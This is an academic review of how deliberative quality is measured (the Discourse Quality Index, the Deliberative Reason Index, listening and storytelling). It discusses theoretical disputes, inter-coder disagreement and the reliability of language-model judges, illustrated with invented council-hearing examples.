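Flechtner (2026) argues in *The Deliberative Deficit* that the DQI and its automated relative AQuA "capture how agents talk, not whether they reason together". Flechtner is writing about discussions among language models, but the objection applies equally to a town council. The councillor who told Mr Doyle that he was right to fear for his shop may have weighed his argument and changed her plan, or she may have written that sentence the night before because it sounds gracious. The DQI gives her a 3 for respect toward counterarguments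 either way, and so would a model judge that matched the coders perfectly.

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) add in *How Deliberation Happens* that the DQI mostly scores individuals and then aggregates their scores, whereas reasoning together is a property of a group. Most of the DQI scores for a debate would stay the same if its speeches were shuffled.

### What the DQI's own developers say it misses

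In *Discourse Quality Index*, Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) review the measure of the same name (DQI), which Bächtiger and three colleagues published in 2003. They write that the DQI does not measure the substantive quality of arguments or the sincerity of speakers, and that it is not sensitive enough to a discussion's context or goals.

The justification scale does not measure whether a reason is sound. A councillor who says that closing the High Street on Saturdays will end asthma in the town has linked a reason to a demand, so she gets the same score of 2 as a colleague with a sound reason. The participation scale does not account for context, so a disturbing interruption scores 0 even in an assembly whose members heckle to show that they are following. The constructive politics scale does not account for a meeting's goals. A public hearing may exist to let residents air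 grievances before anyone drafts a proposal, and a speaker there who offers no compromise has done nothing wrong but still gets the lowest score.

A model judge might fix some of these problems. Researchers could tell it what a meeting is for, or ask it whether a reason supports the demand, but they would then be scoring something other than the DQI and would need new evidence that the scores were valid. The scores would still not measure sincerity. This omission matters for the DQI, which takes its standard from Habermas, who insists on sincerity. It matters less in the broader school of deliberative theory that Bächtiger et al. (2010) describe, which accepts rhetoric and storytelling and often relaxes or drops the sincerity requirement.

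In *Mapping and Measuring Deliberation*, Bächtiger and Parkinson (2019) take the complaint about context further. They see deliberation as coming and going and spread over many places, and criticise studies that judge a whole political system with tools made for a single meeting. A partisan speech, for example, may score badly but still start a useful argument elsewhere.

### Listening

Deliberation requires listening, which leaves even less of a trace in a transcript than sincerity does. Scudder (2022) concedes at the start of *Measuring Democratic Listening* that listening happens internally, so researchers can measure it only indirectly, by looking for behaviour they expect to accompany it.

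Most attempts to measure listening have looked for responsiveness, on the reasoning that a speaker who mentions an opponent's argument must have heard it. Scudder objects that this puts people who listened but did not reply in the same category as people who did not listen. In the High Street debate, a resident who says nothing all evening but is persuaded by Mr Doyle and votes against the closure would count as a non-listener. The reverse error is also possible, since a speaker can mention an argument only to move on from it.

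With her Listening Quality Index, Scudder tries to observe the act of listening itself, separately from the conditions that make it possible and the results it may have. She finds that each existing measure fails when used alone, so she combines several of them with new ones. The result is a lexical scale, a term she takes from John Rawls's idea of lexical priority, in which a later requirement counts only once the earlier ones are met. A speaker who fails the first requirement cannot make up for it by doing well on the third, as she could if the researcher added up the scores. Scudder intends the index for parliaments, citizens' forums and experiments.

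The paper is conceptual, and its main contribution to the debate about scoring is to separate degrees of listening that a yes-or-no code for replies treats as the same. The problem Scudder starts from remains, because everything on the scale is still only a sign of listening. A model that receives only text also lacks some of the signs an observer in the room would use, such as whether people look up when an opponent speaks.

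### Meta-consensus

If talk is a poor guide to participants' thinking, researchers can ask them directly before and after the discussion, but they need to know what change to look for. Early theorists expected good deliberation to end in consensus. Critics replied that people with different values will rarely agree on everything and that pressure to agree can silence minorities.

In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) proposed meta-consensus instead, agreement about the terms of a dispute rather than its outcome. They distinguish three kinds, and people could reach all three and still vote on opposite sides. In the High Street debate, normative meta-consensus would mean that shopkeepers and wheelchair users each accept the other side's concern as legitimate. Epistemic meta-consensus would mean that both sides accept certain claims as credible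 and relevant, perhaps about how many customers arrive by car. Preference meta-consensus would mean that they agree on which options are open to the council.

In *The Ends of Deliberation* (2007), Niemeyer and Dryzek paired meta-consensus with a second ideal, inter-subjective rationality. A group has it when any two members agree about the reasons about as much as they agree about what to do.

### The Deliberative Reason Index

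The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) turns this second ideal into a number. Participants rate some 20 to 40 statements about the issue, known as considerations, by how far they agree with them, and then rank a handful of policy options. The researcher takes every possible pair of participants and calculates two correlations, one between their ratings of the considerations and one between their rankings of the options. Both are Spearman correlations, which compare the order in which two people place things and run from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Flechtner gives the formula as

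DRI = 1 − (2 / number of pairs) × the sum over all pairs of |correlation of considerations − correlation of preferences|

Suppose three residents fill in a survey about the High Street.

| Pair | Considerations | Preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Anna and Carol | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ben and Carol | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.1 |

The gaps add up to 0.6. Multiplying by two and dividing by the three pairs gives 0.4, and subtracting that from 1 gives a DRI of 0.6. Ben and Carol are opponents, but they lower the score only a little because they disagree about the reasons almost as much as about the policy. Most of the reduction comes from Anna and Ben, who share most of their reasons but rank the options quite differently.

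A score of 1 means that every gap is zero. Flechtner puts the bottom of the scale at −1, but small groups can score lower, since a gap can be as large as 2. Two people who agree on every consideration but rank the options in opposite orders score −3.

Niemeyer and colleagues applied the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) to 19 forums, most of them made up of randomly selected citizens. The most dramatic case was a citizens' jury in Queensland on the future of the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Daintree rainforest. Jurors rated statements, such as a claim that erosion from the road was permanently damaging the coral reefs, and ranked five options, from laying bitumen to closing the road. Before the jury met, its members agreed more about the considerations than about the policy, and their DRI was −0.07. Niemeyer and colleagues blame misleading claims by public campaigns on both sides, which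 had separated people's preferences from their other beliefs. Afterwards the jury's DRI was 0.49. The DRI rose in 16 of the 19 forums, and taking part in a forum raised it by 0.113 on average.

### Whether consistency is good reasoning

The DRI measures consistency, and a group can be consistent for bad reasons. Three party members who complete the survey from the same leaflet have no gaps and score a perfect 1. So do people who all hold the same false belief and draw the same conclusion from it. The formula also cannot detect whether reasons led to preferences or the reverse. If participants choose a policy first and then adjust their considerations to fit, the correlations move together just as they would if the reasons had come first.

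The hardest case for the index is a group split into two hostile camps. If people give identical answers within each camp and opposite answers across camps, both correlations are 1 for pairs in the same camp and −1 for pairs in different camps. The gap between the two correlations is then zero for every pair, so the DRI is 1, even if each camp regards the other's values as illegitimate and the group therefore has no normative meta-consensus. Flechtner nevertheless describes the DRI as a measure of meta-consensus, defined as a shared understanding of how considerations lead to preferences. Dryzek and Niemeyer's three kinds of meta-consensus instead concern which values, beliefs and options people accept as legitimate. Survey participants report only whether they agree with a statement, not whether they think it deserves a hearing.

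Niemeyer and colleagues answer some of these objections. They say that the DRI by design involves no outside judgment of a group's conclusions, and that people who understand their disagreement have gained something, however sharp it remains. On conformity, they argue that social pressure usually affects positions first. If two people correlate at 0.2 on both considerations and preferences, and group pressure then raises their correlation on preferences to 0.8, the gap grows from 0 to 0.6 and the DRI falls. They admit that pressure that changed both would raise the score, but they note that participants answer in private, and that the plots show pairs who still disagreed about both also becoming more consistent. In a study in Uppsala, the DRI rose in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only took the surveys.

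These are good answers to the charge that forums merely produce conformity, but weaker answers to the objection about hostile camps. Still, the Bloomfield jurors, who came out of a polarised public debate, began with a very low score. Niemeyer and colleagues also acknowledge that giving people information can raise the DRI somewhat, and that this effect is hard to separate from that of discussion.

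### What depends on the survey

The score also depends on who wrote the survey. In the master's thesis *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, Flechtner (2025) explains that the lists of considerations and preferences must be complete, or unexplained gaps will appear. Suppose the High Street survey covers trade, traffic and air quality but not wheelchair access. Two residents agree on nearly all the listed considerations, with a correlation of 0.9. One of them has a mother who uses a wheelchair, so their rankings of the options correlate at −0.4. The gap is 1.3, and the pair looks irrational. If the survey included a few statements about access, their considerations might correlate at 0.1 and the gap would shrink to 0.5, although neither has changed their mind. A discussion that uncovers a good reason missing from the survey could even lower the group's score.

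Researchers usually find the statements through interviews, media analysis and consultations with interested parties. This takes a lot of work, and Flechtner warns that results are hard to compare because there is no standard procedure. The thesis proposes having language models draft statements from a large collection of news articles, which would widen the search, but only to reasons that newspapers print. Niemeyer and colleagues accept that DRI scores are strictly comparable only when groups have answered the same survey, and they use a statistical model that allows for differences between forums.

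The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) can also score random answers as consistent. When people answer at random, most correlations are close to zero, so the gaps between them are small, and the formula counts small gaps as consistency. In *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, Veri (2026), one of the index's developers, simulated groups that answered entirely at random. They averaged 0.39 with 30 respondents and 0.68 with 100. These figures do not carry over directly to the formula above, because the simulation correlates each statement with each option across respondents and compares two halves of the group. In the pairwise formula, the chance score depends on the length of the survey. With 30 statements, random answers would give a DRI of about 0.1 if people ranked five options and nearly 0.4 if they ranked ten. The Bloomfield jury's 0.49 is well above that,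 but a score of 0.4 from a survey with ten options may be due to chance.

Veri's correction gives less weight to a pair of correlations when both are between −0.2 and 0.2. With this correction, random groups score 0.13 with 30 respondents and −0.09 with 100, and results for five Swiss forums hardly change. The paper's printed formula applies the weight to the gap between the two correlations, which would raise the score, but the simulated scores fall, as they would if the weight applied to the credit a pair gets for consistency. *deliberr*, the software that researchers use to calculate the DRI, includes the corrected version. Its manual, *Methods for Deliberation Analysis* (2026), also describes a permutation test, which estimates how often chance would produce a score as high as the observed one.

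### Talk as a necessary condition

People who score transcripts can concede most of this and still defend their work. Steenbergen and colleagues knew they were leaving sincerity out. Their defenders need only claim that observable talk is necessary for deliberation, even if it is not sufficient. If nobody in a meeting gives a reason or answers anyone else, its members have not reasoned together, whatever they were thinking. On this view, a low score is evidence that a group did not deliberate, even if a high score is little evidence that it did.

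Flechtner accepts a version of this argument. Groups must pass three tests, on the quality of their talk, the DRI and the diversity of views they start with. A group that fails any one cannot claim to have deliberated, while passing all three is evidence of deliberation but not proof. Flechtner also admits that the DRI records only a behavioural signature of reasoning and misses power, recognition and forms of communication other than argument. Researchers have to infer people's reasoning from the survey, just as they do from the transcript. On this view, a city could use justification scores to flag a discussion that had gone badly wrong, but not to certify that one had gone well.

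The defence is convincing for a meeting with no reasons and no replies. It is weaker for the middle of the scale, because a codebook can miss reasons that are there, such as the tenant's story about damp. According to *Intersubjective reasoning in political deliberation* (2019), a working paper on the ideas behind the DRI, the shared logic that links a group's considerations to its preferences is partly implicit. A committee whose members have worked together for years may reason well together while leaving half its reasons unsaid, and its justification scores would then be mediocre.

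Researchers could find out how often this happens by scoring the talk in a set of forums and surveying the participants. In 2023, Niemeyer and colleagues suggested combining the DQI with the DRI in this way. Flechtner has since applied both AQuA and the DRI to 1,320 discussions, but the participants were language models.

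## The case that the standards themselves are disputed

Niemeyer and colleagues suggest scoring a forum's talk and also surveying its members, but this gives a fuller picture only if both measures are based on the same theory of good discussion. Deliberative theorists do not share such a theory, and they disagree about whether an angry speech, a joke or a personal story counts as deliberation. Whoever writes a codebook therefore has to take a side before anyone scores any text. In *Conceptualising and measuring deliberative quality*, Bitonti and Gherghina reviewed the available measures and found that they rest on different normative assumptions and use different methods, which makes their results hard to compare.

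On this view, "deliberative quality" refers to several constructs, so a kappa of 0.9 between a model judge and its coders would show only that both were applying the same one.

### Who sounds reasonable

The argument began as an attack on deliberative democracy itself. In *Against Deliberation*, the political scientist Lynn Sanders (1997) objects that deliberation favors people who can give reasons in the approved form. Some people have had years of practice at sounding measured and general, usually through their schooling and work, and listeners tend to mistake that practice for good judgment. A group may then follow its most privileged members while everyone believes that the better argument won. Sanders adds that deliberation cannot create the equality it needs to work fairly. As an alternative she proposes testimony, in which people tell others what has happened to them without first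 having to present it as a common concern.

The philosopher Iris Marion Young made a related case in her 1996 essay *Communication and the Other*, but she wanted to widen deliberation rather than replace it. She added greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to critical argument, valuing them as "ways of speaking across difference in the absence of significant shared understanding" (reproduced in The Evergreen State College's *Elements of communicative democracy*). Greeting acknowledges the other people present before argument begins. Rhetoric fits a speech to its audience and occasion, often with emotional or figurative language. Storytelling, according to Evergreen's notes on the essay, shows listeners what it is like to occupy a particular social position, where the values of people there come from, and how the rest of society looks from that position.

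Young later wrote about protest in *Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy* (2001), an imagined exchange between a supporter of deliberation and an activist who would rather picket a meeting than join it. If a council invites residents to discuss which flats to repair first, having already ruled out spending more on repairs, a resident who contributes calmly has accepted that limit. A resident can dispute it by picketing the building, but the Discourse Quality Index hardly registers this kind of protest, except as an interruption if the activist comes inside and heckles.

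In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young also criticises the idea, held by many theorists, that citizens must leave their local loyalties and affiliations behind and look for what they have in common. The DQI's content category follows this idea, since it ranks an appeal to a group's interests below an appeal to the common good.

Permitting more forms of expression may still not be enough. Pottle argues in *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation* that the concepts people bring to a debate already reflect the outlook of advantaged groups, so others struggle to make themselves understood even under the fairest rules. If a council's paperwork has a box for "condensation" and none for "damp", a tenant who reports a wet wall has to use a word that implies she caused it. She has this problem whether she tells a story or makes a formal argument, and no codebook that scores speeches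 one at a time would detect it.

### Type I and type II deliberation

In *Disentangling Diversity in Deliberative Democracy* (2010), Bächtiger, Niemeyer and colleagues sorted these positions into two ideal types, but expected most real theories to fall somewhere in between. Three of the five researchers had helped create the DQI, and Niemeyer is one of the developers of the Deliberative Reason Index.

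| | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|
| Main source | Habermas's theory of communicative action | Critics and revisers of Habermas, such as Young and Dryzek |
| Forms of speech | Reasons, and replies to reasons | Also rhetoric, humour, emotion, testimony and stories |
| Sincerity | Required | Relaxed or dropped |
| Self-interest | Speakers test it against everyone's interests | Admitted as information about what people need |
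| Good outcome | Consensus based on reasons | Left open; meta-consensus is one candidate |

The DQI is a type I measure. Habermas endorsed it as capturing "essential features of proper deliberation", though his later political theory had moved some way toward type II. He came to accept fair compromises as legitimate outcomes and all forms of communication as inputs, but he still held that the main purpose of the process is to sort out which claims people can justify.

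The two types of deliberation require coders to count different things and to read different parts of a debate. The political theorist Mark Warren, whom Bächtiger and colleagues place at the far end of type II, defines deliberation by the effects of speech. He counts an angry demonstration as a contribution if it is needed to make others notice an unpleasant fact, whatever the demonstrators intended. A type I coder can score a speech from its text and the debate before it, but a coder using Warren's definition would also have to read what came after to see whether anyone noticed. A model judge that rates comments one at a time cannot do this, however good its instructions.

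### An angry story at a hearing

Take an invented case. A council committee is hearing evidence on whether the city should inspect rented flats every year. Mr Pryce, who represents landlords, has asked the committee to leave inspections to the owners, because most damp comes from tenants who keep their windows shut. Ms Farrell, a tenant, replies:

> My boy has been in hospital twice since Christmas. The wall over his bed is black. I rang you people eleven times and you sent me a leaflet about opening windows. He sleeps in his coat, Mr Pryce, because the window is open. Everybody on our landing has the same wall. You would not keep a dog in there, and you stand up and tell them it is our fault. Get somebody in to look at those flats.

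The type I column below uses the 2003 DQI. For type II, Bächtiger and colleagues offer conditions rather than a scale. They accept a story if it supplies information, perspectives or implicit arguments that the group would otherwise lack, helps people whom the usual rules unjustly disadvantage, or builds the trust and respect that later discussion needs. They also cite Dryzek, who would exclude any communication that involves coercion or cannot connect the particular to the general.

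| Part of the speech | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|
| The story as a reason | 1: illustrations only | Counts: the committee did not know about the eleven calls or the open window |
| "Everybody on our landing" | 0: a group's interest | Connects her case to a general problem |
| The remark about the dog | 0 for respect toward Mr Pryce's demand | Harsh, but not a threat |
| The reply about windows | 1: mentions his argument and degrades it | Counts: it is evidence against his argument |
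| "Get somebody in" | 0: no compromise | No requirement to compromise |

Ms Farrell gets 2 out of 6 on the three-part total that Steenbergen and colleagues calculated for the Commons debate. She gets 1 for justification, 0 for the common good, and 1 for saying nothing explicit about the merits of the tenants whom inspections would help. The average Commons speech scored just under 4, and the councillor who wanted to close the High Street scored 5. Yet Ms Farrell is the only person at the hearing who has offered evidence about whether open windows prevent damp.

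The DQI has no category for anger, so her anger alone does not lower her score. She loses marks for aiming it at Mr Pryce and more for leaving her reasoning unstated, though a generous coder could decide that everyone understood the link between black walls and inspections and raise her justification score to 2. Her only demand comes in her last sentence. Without it, coders would have skipped the speech, and it would not have counted towards the hearing's scores.

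A speaker can also fail Type II standards. If she had told Mr Pryce that she knew where he lived, she would have failed Dryzek's test for coercion. Without the sentence about the landing, the committee could not have told whether she was describing one bad flat or a bad building.

A type I theorist need not dismiss Ms Farrell. Following Habermas's later work, Bächtiger and colleagues distinguish assessing the moral claims behind an angry protest from trying to carry out that assessment through an angry protest. On that reading, Ms Farrell has given the committee something to reason about, and the members still have to do the reasoning. Her low score misleads only if someone treats it as a measure of what she contributed.

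### Scores and social position

If Sanders and Young are right, people with more education and status should score higher on type I measures, and they generally do. Kim (2025), in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, cites studies by Jennstål, Pedrini and Patricia Mockler in which political elites scored higher than citizens. Mockler's 2022 study, *Measuring the inclusiveness of deliberation*, examines structural inequality and the DQI. Kim takes the gap as a sign that social position makes people more familiar with the style the index is built around. Himmelroos applied the DQI to four citizen forums and found the talk very respectful but the arguments less refined than those of elected representatives. In Chile's constitutional consultation of 2015–2016, according to *Citizens at the forefront of the constitutional debate*, the best-argued contributions came from the most developed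 municipalities.

A gap between politicians and citizens is weak evidence of bias, since politicians argue for a living and may be better at it. Differences among ordinary citizens are stronger evidence. Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016), in *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, applied an updated DQI to small-group discussions among citizens of several European countries. Some participants scored high on every standard, but working-class participants were less likely to do so. Kim adds that working-class participants lost marks mainly because they did not mention the global economy, which coders took as a sign of concern for the common good, and not because they failed to give reasons. Someone who talks about what a policy would do to her own town would then score lower because of her choice of example.

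Kim's own study used software instead of coders to analyse 9,810 speeches by 664 young Americans, who discussed electoral reform, climate policy and economic inequality in online groups over two days in 2021. One program, built on the language models BERT and GPT-4, counted speeches that contained an argument for or against a proposal. Another scored "analytical thinking" from the frequency of small words. Articles and prepositions raise this score, and pronouns, negations and auxiliary verbs lower it. The score is almost purely a measure of formal style, so Ms Farrell, who uses a pronoun in every sentence, would score low whatever she reported.

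Men gave 19 per cent more justified speeches than the comparison group on the first day and 33 per cent more on the second. But they also spoke for 34 and 54 per cent longer, so they gave roughly a tenth fewer justified speeches per minute. White participants and those who already had a degree also gave more justified speeches. Across all participants, the number of justified speeches correlated with speaking time at about 0.95. The advantage Kim found in justification therefore mostly reflects longer speaking time, which is a real inequality but not evidence that men or graduates argue better.

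Sanders's fear that articulate members would sway the group has less support. Kim checked whether each group's average opinion moved toward the views its advantaged members had held beforehand. It did in 48 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on how Kim defined advantage, which is close to chance. The participants were mostly college students who had volunteered, and they used a platform with automated moderation, so the result could be different in a town meeting dominated by its loudest members.

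None of these studies shows that the index is wrong, because schooling is unequal and even a perfectly accurate measure of skill in argument would reflect that. Sanders could accept every number and object only to calling them "quality". To separate bias from accuracy, a researcher would have to hold the reasons constant and vary the style, for instance by giving coders both Ms Farrell's speech and a version rewritten by a housing lawyer.

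### Making room for stories

The DQI's developers have responded to some of this. The Deliberative Democracy Institute's *Bachtiger*, a set of notes on a 2009 revision of the index, lists a finer justification scale, on which a speaker can earn a top mark either by examining one problem in depth or by giving several reasons. It also lists new type II categories for storytelling and negotiation, with threats and promises as the signs that a negotiation is not deliberative. Kim reports that a later version accepts a story as a form of justification. AQuA also scores storytelling, with a weight that comes from lay readers rather than from theory.

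Someone still has to decide how to score a story. If coders add one point for telling a story to the old six-point total, Ms Farrell scores 3 out of 7. If they instead count her story as a complete justification, she scores 3 out of 6. If they also give an appeal to a group's interest the one point reserved for an appeal to the common good, she scores 4 out of 6, about level with the average Commons speech. Although all three codebooks "include storytelling", choosing among them means choosing a theory.

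Reliability is another difficulty. The institute's notes quote Francesca Polletta and John Lee, who studied public deliberation after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as finding that a story's openness to interpretation was a "surprising deliberative resource" for people with marginalised views. Listeners who would reject a blunt claim can relate to a story in their own way. But coders disagree about texts that invite several readings, and their disagreement over Ms Farrell is informative if it arises because they hold different theories.

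Bächtiger and colleagues have a deeper worry, which they call concept stretching. If all communication that influences people in a conflict is deliberation, then a demagogue's anecdote and a polite lie count as deliberation too. Suppose the next speaker at the hearing tells a vivid and false story about a migrant family who wrecked their flat. If the codebook covers only whether a speaker told a story, he gets the same mark as Ms Farrell. A criterion that everybody meets also cannot distinguish good meetings from bad ones, as happened with participation in the Commons debate. They also have a practical objection, and ask, "people tell stories or testify, and then what?"

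Young anticipated much of this. By their account, she meant greeting, rhetoric and narrative to add to argument, not replace it, and she still expected participants to demand reasons of one another and examine them critically. Dryzek's two tests serve the same purpose. So the theorists disagree less than their quarrel over labels suggests, and few of them would score the false story highly. The remaining difference still matters a good deal for measurement, because somebody has to judge whether a story informs or manipulates. Type I coders mostly avoided such judgments by scoring the form of an argument, which is why they agreed so well.

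Bächtiger and colleagues propose dividing a process into stages. Stories, jokes and protest could come early, to offset inequalities of power and put people at ease, and the group would later weigh those contributions as arguments. Bächtiger and colleagues would call the whole process truly deliberative only if at least one stage met type I standards. Ms Farrell's hearing would pass if, after the testimony, the committee compared the cost of inspections with the cost of hospital stays and answered Mr Pryce properly. A researcher who averaged the DQI over the whole evening would give the committee a lower score because it listened to tenants first.

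Bächtiger and colleagues also suggest asking participants to rate the discussion on the DQI's scales, and trusting a score more when trained coders and participants agree on it. Participants can catch sarcasm and shared background that outsiders miss. Their ratings help less where Sanders's criticism applies most, because people who have learned to see their way of talking as unreasonable may rate themselves lower. Bächtiger and colleagues concede that participants' ratings are not enough under gross ideological domination.

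Automated tools have mostly not adopted these refinements. Carstens and Friess (2024), in *AI Within Online Discussions*, argue that these tools focus on rationality and civility, and so risk favouring educated users and excluding minority voices, a risk that grows if a classifier mistakes dialect for rudeness. Bächtiger and Lindell note that researchers also have no threshold for high or low deliberative quality, and cite Dryzek's remark that the DQI is "just a comparative measure".

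A comparison can still hold under competing standards, and model judges make this easy to check. A city choosing between two formats for public hearings could have a model score every transcript with a type I codebook and again with a type II one. If the same format scores higher both times, officials can choose it without settling the dispute. If the result changes, they have to decide whether they hold hearings to test arguments or to find out what residents know.

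## What disagreement between coders shows

Coders with different codebooks will score Ms Farrell's speech differently, but coders who share a codebook often disagree too. Suppose three coders use the DQI to score her justification and give it 1, 1 and 2. Most research teams would record the majority label, 1, and use it to train or test a model. Whether this makes sense depends on why the third coder chose 2.

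A coder who disagrees with the other two may have made a mistake, and majority voting corrects many mistakes. If each of the three coders gets a yes-or-no code wrong one time in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong only about one time in ten. A model that reproduces the majority label would then be more accurate than a typical coder.

Perhaps coders disagree because the codebook is vague. DQI coders may credit an unstated link between a reason and a demand, but they will differ over how obvious the link has to be. The majority label then reflects how one team interpreted the rule. A model trained on those labels learns that team's interpretation, and its scores will agree less with those of a team that interprets the rule differently, until somebody rewrites the rule.

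A third coder may disagree with the other two because she believes that a story can be a complete reason. Suppose 40 per cent of competent coders share her view. If researchers pick three coders at random, a majority will hold it about 35 per cent of the time, so the recorded score depends partly on whom they hired. A model that matches the recorded scores perfectly reproduces one side of this disagreement, and the test counts every prediction on the other side as an error.

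Researchers can sometimes tell whether coders disagree because of careless mistakes, a vague rule, or different theories of good deliberation. Careless mistakes are scattered across the texts, and coders usually admit them on a second reading. Disagreements caused by a vague rule cluster in certain kinds of text and shrink when somebody clarifies the rule. Coders who hold different theories are each consistent, and they still disagree after talking it over.

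In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) went through several of these steps with transcripts of online maths tutoring. Two coders had to say why a pupil had got a problem wrong, for example because of an arithmetic error or a mistaken idea. The team revised the codebook over about ten rounds, and the coders practised on more than 500 examples. On 100 new transcripts their kappa was still only 0.588, and they disagreed on 29. They settled all 29 in about 90 minutes, or roughly three minutes each, which suggests coding slips or unclear rules more than conflicting theories, though one coder may have given way to the other.

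### Two coders and two judges on the same turns

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, scored discussions among language models playing Korean citizens. They ran control experiments to test whether the agents influenced one another at all, and also compared human coders with model judges. In each of 35 debates, six GPT-6-sol agents discussed a policy question for three rounds. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored all 630 turns on three DQI criteria and on reciprocity.

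Two of the researchers, both native Korean speakers, then scored 105 of the turns, one from each round of each debate, without seeing the judges' scores. They used the judges' rubric and a short written clarification of each scale. The table gives weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Criterion | Two coders | Two model judges | A coder and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
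| Justification (0–3) | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.03 to 0.32 |
| Common good (0–2) | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Respect (0–2) | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.25 to 0.70 |
| Reciprocity (0–1) | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.27 to 0.59 |

The DQI's designers reached 0.615 on justification in 2003, applying their own detailed coding rules to whole parliamentary speeches. The KAIST rubric describes each level in a few words, such as "one complete reason with linkage", and the turns are only two to four sentences long. The vague codebook therefore probably causes at least some of the disagreement.

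The average scores suggest a more systematic cause than carelessness. One coder's mean score for justification was 1.36 and the other's was 2.39, a full point apart on a four-level scale. Random slips would make both coders' scores noisier but would not make one coder so much stricter. The two seem to have had different ideas of what a complete reason is.

Weighted kappa heavily penalizes a difference of this kind. Suppose one coder gives 0, 1 and 2 equally often and the other always gives exactly one point more. They rank every turn identically, but their weighted kappa is only 0.18 if the penalty grows in proportion to the distance between scores, or 0.57 if it grows with the square of the distance. Coders with a low kappa can therefore still largely agree about which turns are better.

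Both coders scored justification lower in the third round than in the first, from 1.97 to 1.11 for one and from 2.66 to 2.14 for the other, and the model judges' average also fell. They all agree that justification declined during the debates, but the two coders differ on whether the agents justified their views well, since one's score of 1.36 is closer to an incomplete reason and the other's 2.39 is better than one complete reason.

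Both human coders found fewer appeals to the common good than either AI judge did. The coders' average scores were 0.93 and 0.59, while the judges' were 1.21 and 1.48. A researcher with only the judges' scores would see moderate agreement between two models from different companies and would not know that both coders had scored lower.

Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-6-sol to score the debates it had produced. On justification, it gave itself an average of 2.75 out of 3, against 1.95 from the two other judges, and its weighted kappa with them was only 0.11 and 0.08. The researchers therefore left its scores out of the main results. The high scores may reflect self-preference, the tendency of model judges to favour their own output. But GPT-6-sol scored only its own debates, so it may just score generously in general. The more lenient human coder's average, 2.39, was closer to GPT-6-sol's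 than to the other coder's, so the human scores do not show which model was too generous.

### Codebooks that models agree on

The judges in KAIST's data agreed with each other more than the coders did on every criterion. Shizgal and colleagues use this kind of agreement to choose between codebooks for their Computational Discourse Quality Index (C-DQI). They argue that models from different organisations, trained on different data, should have different biases, whereas human coders often share a background. If such models agree on how to apply a criterion, the criterion is probably clear, and the scores are probably not a quirk of one model.

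They tested the idea on 100 transcripts of committee meetings about bills in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, which they cut into 700 segments of up to 1,500 words. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and five open-weight models, including one built for Hebrew, scored every segment on every category of each codebook. A meeting's score is the average over its segments and then over the categories.

The team wrote six codebooks in four ways. The baseline adapted the DQI. For a "top-down" codebook, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro academic work on deliberation and asked it for metrics. For the "bottom-up" approach, they gave it ten transcripts and no theory. This produced three codebooks, one from an English prompt, one from a Hebrew prompt, and one that they made by merging the first two by hand. A "hybrid" codebook used both the academic work and the transcripts.

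| Codebook | Alpha among the models | Best category | Worst category | Correlation with separate rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up, Hebrew prompt | 0.58 | Decorum and tone, 0.80 | Chair's efficiency, 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Bottom-up, English prompt | 0.57 | Procedural decorum, 0.83 | Emotional regulation, 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Bottom-up, merged | 0.57 | Procedural decorum, 0.80 | Emotional regulation, 0.19 | 0.61 |
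| Top-down | 0.49 | Respect and civility, 0.79 | Level of justification, 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Hybrid | 0.46 | Civility and conflict management, 0.69 | Moderator efficacy, 0.22 | 0.61 |
| DQI | 0.40 | Respect toward groups, 0.60 | Level of justification, 0.08 | 0.59 |

Shizgal and colleagues conclude that codebooks drawn from the data are more reliable and about as valid as those drawn from theory. Models may agree more when using the data-driven codebooks because these leave out the level of justification and engagement with counterarguments, which are hard for models to score consistently, and add decorum, which is easy. Some of the gain in agreement therefore comes from measuring something else. A researcher who kept revising a codebook to raise alpha would probably end up with a good measure of decorum rather than of deliberative quality.

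*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a 2026 study of models that rate the safety of AI responses in several languages, reports a similar pattern. Agreement was fairly high and stable on explicit, observable features, such as whether a response refuses a violent request, but weak on cultural sensitivity. In deliberation, insults are usually explicit, while the link between a reason and a demand often has to be inferred.

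The DQI's 0.08 for justification is partly an artefact of the set-up. The DQI normally scores one speech at a time, but here the model scores whole segments, and a full segment contains more than 50 turns averaging 26 words each. Under the adapted instructions, the model should give the highest level whose requirements are met. Fifty turns will often include two complete justifications, so a model that follows this rule literally will give most segments the top score, while another may judge the segment as a whole. Justification was also the judges' weakest category in the KAIST study, which scored single turns, so the unit of analysis cannot explain all of the difficulty.

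The dispute between theorists also reappears in these codebooks. Bereaved parents sometimes testify to Knesset committees. The merged bottom-up codebook lists "uncontrolled tension" when grieving citizens confront lawmakers as a sign of low emotional regulation, which lowers a meeting's score. The hybrid codebook, which draws on Young's side of the debate, treats these parents' stories as a legitimate way to influence a law and rates how well a committee makes room for them. A committee that let Ms Farrell speak could therefore lose points under the first codebook and gain them under the second, and a reader could not tell this from either alpha.

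### Why several models can be wrong together

The case for trusting agreement between models assumes that their biases differ. Suppose instead that each judge's score is the sum of the discussion's true quality, a tendency to overrate polite phrasing that all the judges share, and a small error of its own. If true quality and the shared tendency vary equally and independently, each with a variance of 1, and the error has a variance of 0.25, then any two judges correlate at

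2 / 2.25 = 0.89

but each correlates with true quality at only

1 / √2.25 = 0.67

Averaging six judges raises that to 0.70, and averaging a thousand raises it only to 0.71, because averaging removes their individual errors but not the tendency they share.

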